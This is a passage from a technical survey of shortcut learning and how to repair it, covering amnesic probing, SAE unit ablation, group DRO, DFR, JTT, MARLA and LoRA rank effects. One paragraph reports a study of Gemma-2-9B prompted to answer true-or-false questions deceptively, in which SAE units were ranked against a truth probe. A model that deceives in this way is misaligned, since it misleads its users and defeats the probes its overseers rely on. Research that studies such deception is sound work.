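Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT tests with methods that alter the representations less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of the rest. The table shows word accuracy, which was 94.1% before removal.

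| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random projections, so its results are not evidence that BERT used those two. LEACE and mean projection did more damage than their random controls every time. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the INLP results suggested. Removing grammatical relations led to a drop of 7 points with LEACE and 85 with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the phrase-boundary tests. Excess damage is less likely to be a problem there, because INLP removed few directions and accuracy did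 not fall.

The choice of method also affects where a feature seems to matter. Removing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time with LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. With INLP, the effect was largest at layer 6. Probe accuracy for parts of speech is highest before layer 11, so the layer where it is highest may be the wrong place to intervene.

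### Switching off sparse autoencoder units

An SAE writes an activation as

x = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b + ε,

where fᵢ is how active unit i is, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the activation, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. To switch off a set of units, one subtracts their terms fᵢdᵢ and keeps ε. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) keeps ε for this reason, so that the test measures the effect of the chosen units without adding the SAE's own errors.

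Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced the SHIFT procedure and tested it on a classifier trained on biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced test data, the classifier's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9%. After they switched off the units that a human reviewer had judged irrelevant to the task, the answers matched gender 54.0% of the time and profession 88.5%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The classifier's weights had not changed, so this is good evidence that it had relied on those units. Switching off individual neurons instead raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%.

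Choosing units by their alignment with a probe works less well. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Gemma-2-9B when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE units by |⟨w, dᵢ⟩|, where w is the weight vector of a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each unit's activity. Only 12 units were in the top 100 of both rankings.

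Switching off 16 units that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and switching off 54 changed 27%. Switching off units favoured only by the probe changed 6%, and switching off random units changed 1%. Nearly every response was still a valid "True" or "False", so the model had not broken down. The gap was smaller when the units were chosen on half the data and tested on the other half. In that test, switching off shared units changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only units.

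Part of the problem may be that the probe ranking ignores fᵢ, so it can favor units that align well with the probe but are hardly ever active. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, intervening on the selected units changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for units chosen by alignment alone.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found the same problem in a small artificial model whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 units that matched a true feature's direction were never active when the feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a badly trained one. Switching off such a unit has no effect, even if the model uses the feature. In some cases, adding the unit's direction to the activations still changed the output strongly. This happened when two features pointed in opposite directions and the unit was active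 for only one of them. Bal's check of an SAE for GPT-2 small found 1 inactive unit among 7 matches, too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Several directions and later layers

An intervention may have a small effect because it changed only part of the feature, as with the single units of the aircraft classifier in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of directions. INLP's inefficiency may account for some of those directions, since *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) hid gender from linear classifiers about as well with one mean projection as INLP did with 35 rounds.

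When matched inputs are available, we can use them to check directly how much of the model's reliance on a feature v captures. If replacing the background behind a bird changes the score by 4, but swapping the coordinate along v changes it by only 1, then v carries at most a small part of the background information the model uses.

Later layers can recover information that an edit seems to have removed. When Fel and colleagues used LEACE to erase background information in the middle of an image network, linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. A test that edits only one layer can therefore underestimate reliance on a feature.

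*LEACE* introduces *concept scrubbing*, which addresses this by erasing the feature at every layer. It fits a LEACE edit to the first layer's activations, applies it, and passes the edited activations on before fitting the next layer's edit. The layers are fitted in order because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so edits fitted on the unedited model could fail.

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 30B, an older language model, raised its prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. An erasure method that does not adjust for correlations between activations raised the loss to 3.16, which is worse than predicting from word-piece frequencies alone (2.90). Using that method would have greatly overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech. Part of speech is a very broad property, and the paper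 leaves open whether scrubbing works as cleanly on narrower ones.

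## Reweighting data and retraining the classifier

Once a test has shown that a classifier relies on the background, the standard fixes give more weight to training images in which the background doesn't match the bird. These images, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are the only ones from which the model can learn to rely on the bird instead. Some methods need a group label for every training image, while others need group labels only for a small balanced set. The methods that need the fewest group labels try to identify the mismatched images from the model's errors.

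### Balanced sampling and group DRO

If every training image has a group label, the simplest fix is to sample the four groups equally often. This is equivalent to weighting each example in group g by N/(4n_g), where N is the number of training images and n_g is the size of the group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 21.4 and a landbird on land gets 0.34. With all groups weighted this way, the background matches the label half the time. In the earlier logistic regression, the initial growth rate of the weight on the spurious feature would be ½ × 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 instead of 1.35, and the weight would stay at zero however large the feature's amplitude.

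Deep networks are harder to fix by reweighting because training repeats the same 56 images of waterbirds on land, and a network can memorise them. Discarding images until every group has 56 avoids the repetition but leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

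min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group. At each step it multiplies q_g by exp(ηL_g), rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network on Σ q_g L_g. Suppose that η = 0.1 and that three groups have a loss of 0.1 while the fourth has a loss of 2. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the fourth group's weight would rise from 25% to 69%.

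This objective has little effect on a network that can fit every training image, because its training loss is near zero in all groups even if it fails on new exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong weight decay or early stopping. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group, because a small group's training loss predicts its test loss less accurately. With C = 1, this adds 0.134 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) lists group DRO's WGA as 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

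### Groups left out of the objective

Group DRO protects only the groups that someone has listed. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a result about the others, their Proposition 3.3. Divide a population into two or more groups. For at least one of them, leaving that group out of the group DRO objective has one of two consequences:

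- The ERM model is also an optimal solution of the incomplete objective, so group DRO need not improve on it.
- Some optimal solution of the incomplete objective has a higher loss on the omitted group than the ERM model does.

An invented choice between two models shows both outcomes.

| Model | Loss on the majority (90% of the data) | Loss on the minority (10%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
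| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.155 |

ERM picks A, while group DRO with both groups picks B. If we omit the minority group, group DRO also picks A. If we omit the majority group, it still picks B, whose loss on the majority is three times as high as A's.

The proof relies on ERM having the lowest average loss, which means that any model with different group losses must do worse than ERM on at least one group. If the solution of the complete group DRO objective differs from ERM, the proof works by omitting a group on which that solution does worse than ERM. If the omission lowers the best achievable worst-group loss, a solution of the incomplete objective can't do better on the omitted group than the complete solution did, since it would then have a lower worst-group loss over all groups than the complete solution, which already minimizes that loss. If the omission doesn't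 lower it, the complete solution is also optimal for the incomplete objective and is itself the harmful example. If the complete solution is equivalent to ERM, the group to omit is the one on which ERM does best.

This is an existence result, so it doesn't show that every omitted group suffers or that the harmed group is the one people are likely to forget. In the table, group DRO also picks B when it includes the majority, so the omission didn't cause the harm.

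Gourabathina and colleagues give more direct evidence from artificial data in which the omitted group had the opposite spurious correlation to the listed groups. In 12 settings, group DRO's accuracy on the omitted group was 6 to 40 points lower than ERM's. This is close to a worst case, because the correlations conflicted directly and group DRO gave the omitted group's examples no weight.

Training with incomplete group labels worked much better on real data. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the researchers gave the methods labels for only one identity, such as comments that mention Muslims, and then tested them on groups defined by eight identities. Group DRO's WGA was 63% to 67%, compared with 48% for ERM. On CheXpert's chest X-rays, Group DRO's WGA was about 70% with labels for only race or only gender and 74.5% with both, compared with 41.7% for ERM.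 On this evidence, partial group labels are worth using, although they don't guarantee good performance on the groups they miss.

### Retraining the last layer

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, needs far fewer group labels. It takes a network trained by ERM, freezes everything below the last layer, and fits a new readout on a small set D with equally many examples from each group:

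min over w, b of (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(⟨w, zᵢ⟩ + b, yᵢ), summed over the examples in D.

Here zᵢ is the frozen representation of example i. Implementations often add a penalty on the size of w.

Retraining the readout on balanced data can work because ERM often learns the core feature well enough but gives it too little weight. The toy readout s = z₁ + 2z₂ labelled every bird by its background even though z₁ held all the information needed about the bird. In a balanced set, z₂ no longer helps predict the label, so a new readout can use z₁ alone. The same happened on a larger scale in Tsoy and Konstantinov's hybrid networks, where retraining the readout removed most of the added error.

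In its original tests, DFR had a WGA of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. The balanced set came from held-out data and could be a quarter of the size of the training set. More recent comparisons have tried much smaller sets. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues varied the number of labelled images per group on Waterbirds and ISIC. ISIC is a set of skin images in which coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases and 0.5% of the malignant ones. The table shows DFR's WGA.

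| Network and dataset | Before repair | 25 per group | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 20.6% | 30.3% | 58.4% | 73.0% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 56.0% | 58.2% | 57.0% |

In the first row, DFR made the network worse when it had fewer than about 100 images per group. The readout of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 numbers per image, so many weightings can separate 100 labelled images, and most may not generalise. The network's features still contained the core information. When Ahsan and colleagues switched off the 1% of SAE units most correlated with the bandages and kept the original readout, WGA on ISIC rose to 74.9% with the same 25 labels per group.

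In the last row, extra labels made no difference. Group subsampling, which normally trains the whole network, reached 72.1% there with 200 images per group. The limit was probably the information in AlexNet's frozen features, which a new readout cannot change.

### Repairs with eight exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared DFR and group DRO, under harsher conditions, with three methods that draw on explanations of the model. Except in Follicles, each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. P-ClArC removes a concept direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates images in which the spurious feature changes but the class does not, and adds them to the training data. The table shows WGA when the methods that use group labels were given the true labels.

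| Dataset | Before repair | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% |
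| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD did best on average, but unlike the other methods, it had a model trained on balanced data, which was used in place of a human expert to evaluate every generated image. Even with this help, its worst-group accuracy (WGA) on asymmetric Camelyon17 fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

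DFR's poor results were due more to the conditions than to the method. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender fitted DFR's readout to 32 of the images that the network had already trained on. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the readout barely changed. Follicles had 93 images per group, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before the repair. These errors gave DFR something to learn from, and it outperformed the other methods.

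Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage, since Delzer and Bender applied it to the finished ERM network rather than using it from the start. It still had a higher WGA than DFR on seven of the nine datasets, probably because it could change every layer. It also took hundreds of epochs, while DFR took a few.

How much a repair helps also depends on how strong the spurious correlation was. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested repairs, some combined with rebalancing, on data where the correlation was reversed. On altered handwritten digits, the repairs gave no substantial gain over ordinary training until the shortcut's predictivity rose above 85%. At 95%, most raised AUC by about 5 to 10 points.

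### Finding the exceptions without group labels

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses the errors of a first model in place of group labels. It trains a network by ERM for a limited time and collects the training examples that the network gets wrong in an error set E. It then trains a new network on

Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) over examples outside E + λ Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) over examples in E,

with λ > 1. Suppose that the first network follows the background perfectly on Waterbirds. E then contains exactly the 240 exceptions, and λ = 19 gives them the same total weight as the other 4,555 images. This works only if the first network has learned the shortcut but not yet memorised the exceptions. In practice E also contains many ordinary images that are simply hard. Zhao and Zhang found that JTT mistook a large number of majority images for members of the smallest group.

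One method splits the data more cleanly by making the first model more biased. It trains a network on a random 10% of the data, keeps the half of each class that the network classifies most confidently, and trains a new network on that half, which should contain few exceptions to the spurious correlation. After three rounds, the last network's predictions serve as labels for the spurious feature. With these inferred groups, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 91.5% on Waterbirds and 85.9% on CelebA, 1.4 and 2.4 points below its results with true groups. Group DRO's accuracy fell by 2.9 and 3.7 points in the same comparison.

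Zhao and Zhang's reweighting method, FG-CCDB, gives more weight to exceptions to the spurious correlation than group balancing does. If we apply its formula to the true Waterbirds counts, waterbirds on land make up 70% of the sampled images and landbirds on water make up 25%. The background would then match the wrong label in 95% of sampled images, so the method reverses the correlation in the training data instead of removing it. Its worst-group accuracy was still 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA.

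*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR) combines the ideas behind JTT and DFR. It freezes an ERM network and retrains only the readout, on held-out data without group labels, by minimising

Σ μᵢ ℓ(⟨w, zᵢ⟩ + b, yᵢ).

The weight μᵢ is larger when the original network did badly on example i. Unlike JTT, AFR doesn't need to split the examples into correctly and incorrectly classified groups, and it doesn't need a second full training run.

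### MARLA

MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation), the method that Gourabathina and colleagues propose, also reweights examples and changes only the readout, but it confines the change to a few directions. It trains the network by ERM on 80% of the training data and uses the other 20% for the repair:

1. For each held-out example, take the probability pᵢ that the network gives to the true label and compute the weight μᵢ = exp(γ(1 − pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(γ(1 − pⱼ)). A larger γ concentrates the weight on the examples with the lowest pᵢ.
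2. Compute the weighted mean of the representations, z̄ = Σ μᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ = e(xᵢ) is the encoder's output, and then their weighted covariance, Σ_w = Σ μᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ.
3. Take the k eigenvectors of Σ_w with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix V_k. These are the directions in which the heavily weighted examples vary most.
4. Leave the network's scores f(x) as they are and add a correction, so that the new scores are f(x) + AᵀV_kᵀe(x). The matrix A starts at zero, and training chooses it to minimise the loss weighted by μᵢ.

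The matrix A has one row for each direction and one column for each class. With k = 16 and two classes, it has 32 entries, while the full readout of a ResNet-50 would have 4,096 weights.

The toy classifier s = z₁ + 2z₂ shows what the correction can do. It gives a low probability to the true label for the waterbird on land, at (1, −1), and for the landbird on water, at (−1, 1). If these two carry nearly all the weight, in equal shares, the weighted covariance is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] and its top direction is (1, −1)/√2. A correction with k = 1 changes the readout to

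s = (1 + c)z₁ + (2 − c)z₂,

where training sets c. The score for the correct label is now 2c − 1 on the exceptions and still 3 on the other birds. Any c above 0.5 therefore gives a WGA of 100%, but the readout ignores the background only at c = 2. Training has no reason to stop there, because a larger c keeps lowering the loss on the exceptions, and the published experiments put no penalty on the size of A. Beyond c = 2, the model treats a land background as evidence for a waterbird. A high WGA after this repair doesn't prove that the reliance is gone, and matched pairs are still needed to check it.

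Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA with 24 other methods on seven datasets of images, text and patient records. They repeated the comparison with group labels unavailable, available for some of the relevant groups, and available for all of them. MARLA never trains on group labels, so their availability affects only how the researchers choose k, γ and the stopping point. The table shows WGA.

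| Dataset | ERM, no group labels | MARLA, no group labels | MARLA, selected with all group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| MNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 72.1% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

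Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets. With partial labels, it had the highest in six of nine comparisons. When all the groups are known, methods that train on group labels can still do better, as DFR did in its published results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The gain on GRACE means little. About 96% of these patients survived, and the groups depend only on age and sex, so a model can score well in every group by predicting survival for nearly everyone. The ERM model did this and detected 2.3% of the deaths. In another set of results, MARLA detected 78.1% of the deaths, but its WGA was 81.6% instead of 94.2%, so the two sets can't come from the same models.

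Ablations support both parts of the method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with MARLA's directions, 76.6% with the same number of directions from an unweighted covariance, and 64.7% with random ones. Retraining the whole readout with MARLA's weights gave 82.0%. The ERM model's worst group received 12.7 times as much weight as its size would imply, so giving more weight to low-probability examples did emphasize the exceptions.

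The choice of γ is more worrying. The researchers used values up to 8.5 for images but between 200 and 5,000 for text, because a text model's probabilities are bunched together. At γ = 1,000, an example with p = 0.01 gets about 1/8,100 (e⁻⁹) of the weight of an example with p = 0.001. Nearly all the weight then falls on the few texts that the model gets most confidently wrong, and these are likely to include mislabelled texts. Gourabathina and colleagues list noisy labels as a limitation.

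With larger networks, MARLA's worst-group accuracy was lower on Waterbirds and CelebA but higher on CheXpert and MNLI. On Waterbirds, it was 90.1% with ResNet-50, 79.1% with ResNet-101 and 81.5% with ResNet-152. With each of the two larger networks, it was still about 10 points above ERM. Like DFR, MARLA can't recover a core feature that the frozen representation lacks.

### Group labels in model selection

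JTT doesn't train on group labels, but someone has to choose how long to train the first network and how large to make λ. Suppose one setting produces a model that uses only the background, and another produces a model that uses only the bird and is right 92% of the time in every group. On validation data with the same 95% match as the training data, the background model has higher accuracy both on average (95% against 92%) and in each class. Of these measures, only WGA is higher for the bird model (92% against 0%), and computing it requires group labels. A method described as needing no group labels may therefore still depend on them for its success.

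Zhao and Zhang list JTT among the methods that use group labels for validation. When group labels are used to select the model, JTT's published worst-group accuracy is 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When Gourabathina and colleagues selected JTT models by worst-class accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, and the CelebA result was below ERM's. Part of the difference may come from the reimplementation.

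MARLA allows a cleaner comparison because its results with all group labels and with none come from the same training runs. Selecting models with group labels raised its WGA by 2.2 points on CelebA. WGA changed less on the other datasets, and fell by 0.1 points on CheXpert and MNLI. On GRACE, the same change raised JTT from 67.2% to 90.2% and AFR from 52.7% to 87.6%. This is weak evidence about the value of knowing the groups, because selecting by the worst class favors models that detect deaths, while selecting by age and sex groups favors models that predict survival.

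Group knowledge can also enter through the way the validation data are balanced. Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the Waterbirds validation set evenly between the two backgrounds, as they did in the test set. A model that uses only the background gets half of each class wrong on such data, so even worst-class accuracy is enough to detect it. The even split probably also explains why plain retraining on half of that set, without group labels, reached 90.3% for Zheng and colleagues. Someone whose validation data are skewed like the training data shouldn't expect the same result.

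True group labels are not enough either if the validation set has too few exceptions. With two images in a minority group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time will classify both correctly in one case out of four. Delzer and Bender's results show the effect. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, applying P-ClArC near the input worked best on the validation data, while applying it in the middle of the network worked best on the test data. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, group DRO had a WGA of 4.8% with true group labels and 40.8% with labels from SpRAy, even though only a fifth of the labels in one of SpRAy's minority groups were right. Worse labels are unlikely to have made the repair better, so the choice of model was probably close to random. It may be more useful to spend the labelling budget on exceptions for the validation set before choosing between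 repairs.

### When there are no exceptions

Under perfect confounding, all the methods that depend on exceptions in the data fail. Balanced sampling has no waterbirds on land to sample, group DRO can't compute the loss of an empty group, and DFR can't build its balanced set. JTT and AFR still find examples that the model gets wrong, but these are all hard-to-recognise birds on the background that matches their class.

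MARLA would find a direction and train a correction as usual. In the toy example, the remaining birds lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the top direction is (1, 1)/√2 and the corrected readout is s = (1 + c)z₁ + (2 + c)z₂. A waterbird on land, at (1, −1), scores −1 for any c, so the model still classifies it as a landbird. Delzer and Bender note that CFKD can still work in this situation because it generates the missing images and has an expert label them. The other option is to specify the background as the feature to avoid and penalise the model for using it.

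## How adapter rank and other fine-tuning choices change reliance

MARLA restricts its correction to a few directions identified from the model's mistakes. A LoRA adapter is also limited to a few directions, but training determines them, and a shortcut can lower the training loss as readily as a core feature. A small adapter might learn fewer shortcuts because it learns less overall, or it might use its limited capacity for the shortcut if that is easiest to learn.

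### A token that appears in one class

Mateos Salles and colleagues studied how adapter rank affects reliance on spurious features by adding a date, a country name or an HTML tag to training texts from only one class, much as leftover markup can do in scraped data. They used LoRA at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64 on five main models, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The four datasets were film reviews (IMDB), financial texts, multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA) and short biographies labelled by occupation (Bias in Bios).

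In the simplest experiment, every training review in the chosen class contained one date, and the other training reviews contained none. The table shows how rank-64 models classified 25,000 IMDB test reviews when every review contained a date.

| Training data | Answered class 0 | Answered class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

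Both models trained with dates gave about 98% to 99% of the reviews the label that was perfectly confounded with dates in training, whatever the review said. In most runs the date differed from review to review, so the models had learned to look for dates in general. A screen that counts individual words could miss this shortcut, because each date might appear only once or twice. The screen would have to count "any date" as one feature.

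The result also appeared with full fine-tuning, not just LoRA. On IMDB, fully fine-tuned models scored 1.5 to 14.8 points higher when the helpful token was present.

### Why the effect of rank changes direction

To compare ranks, Mateos Salles and colleagues added tokens to half the examples in one class. They then measured the gap between balanced accuracy on test data with tokens added in the same way and balanced accuracy on clean test data, subtracting the second from the first. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies in each class. The next table gives the gap in percentage points for a 335-million-parameter model on IMDB. In the "10%" columns, the added tokens amounted to 10% of the length of each review that received them.

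| Rank | One date | One country | One HTML tag | 10% dates | 10% countries | 10% HTML tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.21 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 11.54 | 8.25 | 9.91 |
| 16 | 4.07 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 4.72 |
| 32 | 3.82 | 2.91 | 2.45 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 4.54 |
| 64 | 3.62 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.26 |

A higher adapter rank was associated with a larger gap when there was one country name or tag, but a smaller gap when there were many tokens. This model did not follow that pattern for single dates, although the 22-million-parameter model did.

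The gap can understate reliance because it only counts errors that the token corrects. On IMDB, only half of the reviews in one of the two classes have tokens, so the gap can't exceed 25 points. A model that gets 96% of that class right without the token can gain at most 1 point, even if the token fully controls its answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had gaps of 0.8 to 1.0 points with many tokens, which could reflect either low reliance or few errors to correct. On CommonSenseQA, which has five possible answers, the maximum gap is 10 points, and several models reached it. Adding the token to the other class, as in the first experiment, would have been a better test.

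The ceiling also helps explain the largest gap in the study, 20.14 points for the 22-million-parameter model at rank 1 with many dates. To gain that much, the model must have misclassified about 81% of the marked reviews before the dates were added. It had learned to give the other answer unless it saw a date, and had learned very little about sentiment.

Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, extends the study and proposes a theory to explain the reversal. Let ψ be the direction in which a token moves the representation, u a direction that carries sentiment, and P_r the projection onto the directions that a rank-r adapter can use. Then ‖P_rψ‖ measures how well the adapter can represent the shortcut, and ‖P_ru‖ measures how well it can represent sentiment. The theory assumes that the shortcut needs very few directions, so ‖P_rψ‖ stops growing at a low rank, while sentiment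 needs many. It predicts that when the token is light, the shortcut alone is enough to minimise the loss, so extra rank only strengthens the shortcut. It also predicts that when tokens are heavy, the shortcut leaves part of the data unexplained, and a higher rank lets the adapter use sentiment to fit that part.

Mateos Salles doesn't present this as a proof, and few parts of it are solid. In both token conditions, the token marked half of one class's examples, so a rule that used only the token would get 75% of the training labels right and leave the same 25% unexplained. The algebra is also a problem. The theory writes the change to a class's weights as Uv, where U has r columns and v has r entries. If training can choose U freely, a single column can produce any change, so the rank sets no limit in this simplified model.

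A simpler explanation is that small adapters learn more slowly. All the models with fewer than a billion parameters had the same learning rate and, in the main runs, 500 training steps. Longer runs with many dates gave the 22-million-parameter model these gaps:

| Rank | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.14 | 6.95 | 5.27 |
| 16 | 8.26 | 5.07 | 4.46 |
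| 32 | 7.71 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| 64 | 6.97 | 4.26 | 4.34 |

The difference between ranks 1 and 64 shrinks from 13 points to less than 1. Perhaps the rank-1 adapter learned the dates quickly when they filled a tenth of the text but needed much longer to learn sentiment. A single country name would be harder to learn, so after 500 steps a small adapter might have learned little about either the name or sentiment. The longer runs used only heavy tokens, so the explanation for the single country name is untested.

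Using one learning rate for every rank can distort comparisons between ranks. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), choosing LoRA's learning rate separately raised its accuracy by 1.88 points on a prompt-safety task and changed the result of its comparison with full fine-tuning from inconclusive to equivalent.

A high rank also helps less consistently under heavy tokens than the IMDB results suggest. Across all four datasets, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of 21 model-dataset combinations and larger in the other 7. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) likewise found that a higher rank helped against one kind of corrupted training data and hurt against another.

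### Cleaning the text and watching attention

If the shortcut is an artefact, one option is to try to remove it before training. Mateos Salles and colleagues tried this with cleaning tools, without specifying what to remove. Grammar correctors left in between 69.5% and 95.1% of the added names and numbers, probably because they don't flag a stray "Houston" as a grammatical error.

Paraphrasing with a language model worked better on some tokens. Llama 3 8B kept 6.7% of HTML tags and 18.7% of country names. The models more often kept names that could belong in a review. For example, Mistral 7B kept "Shakespeare" in about 82% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. In one case, the paraphrasing model treated the stray word "Aquamarine" as the film's title.

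In one experiment, adding a token at test time led to a wrong answer for 50.1% of reviews after ordinary training and 18.8% after training on paraphrased text. An error rate of about 50% is expected if the token decides every answer on a balanced test set. The same type of model ordinarily gets about 20% of this dataset wrong, so paraphrasing may have removed nearly all of the effect, depending on how the study counted existing errors. But when at least 75% of the tokens survived paraphrasing, adding the opposite class's token still changed 62% to 85% of predictions. If the artefact is known to be an HTML tag, it is better to delete the tags with a script.

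Mateos Salles and colleagues also propose a warning sign based on attention, the weights that a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. If token i receives a share aᵢ of the attention, the *attention entropy* is

−Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ.

Attention entropy is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention. In the paper's published examples, a marked review had an entropy of 6.63 to 7.21 bits, and an unmarked one had 7.58 to 7.65. The paper suggests investigating a dataset if one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's.

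Little evidence supports this threshold. The published examples compare one positive review with a different, longer negative review, using a single attention head of the smallest model. Length alone can trigger the warning, since attention spread evenly over 200 tokens has an entropy of 7.64 bits, 93% of the 8.23 bits for 300 tokens. With a single date, the marked review's entropy was also higher at rank 64 than at rank 1 (7.05 against 6.63), although this model's gap grew with rank in that setting. Comparing the same review with and without the date would remove the problem of length, but one could then check directly whether the model's answer changes.

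### Truncating a finished update

Instead of limiting the rank during training, one can train all the weights and reduce the rank of the change afterwards. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_ft − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each component measures how far the input points along vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ and adds that much of uᵢ to the output. The method keeps only the k components with the largest σᵢ and adds them back to W_base. It requires no further training.

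A small example shows when this could remove a shortcut. Suppose a layer receives z₁ for the bird and z₂ for the background, W_base is zero, and later layers turn the output (h₁, h₂) into the score h₁ + 3h₂. All three updates below have singular values 2 and 1.

| ΔW | Score with the full update | Score with the largest component | Waterbird on land, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[2, 0], [0, 1]] | 2z₁ + 3z₂ | 2z₁ | −1, then 2 |
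| [[1, 0], [0, 2]] | z₁ + 6z₂ | 6z₂ | −5, then −6 |
| [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]] | 3z₁ + 5z₂ | 4z₁ + 4z₂ | −2, then 0 |

In the first row, truncation removes the background and corrects the answer. The background had the smaller singular value, but it affected the score more because later layers amplified it. In the second row, truncation removes the bird instead. In the third, both components mix the two features, so truncation can't separate them.

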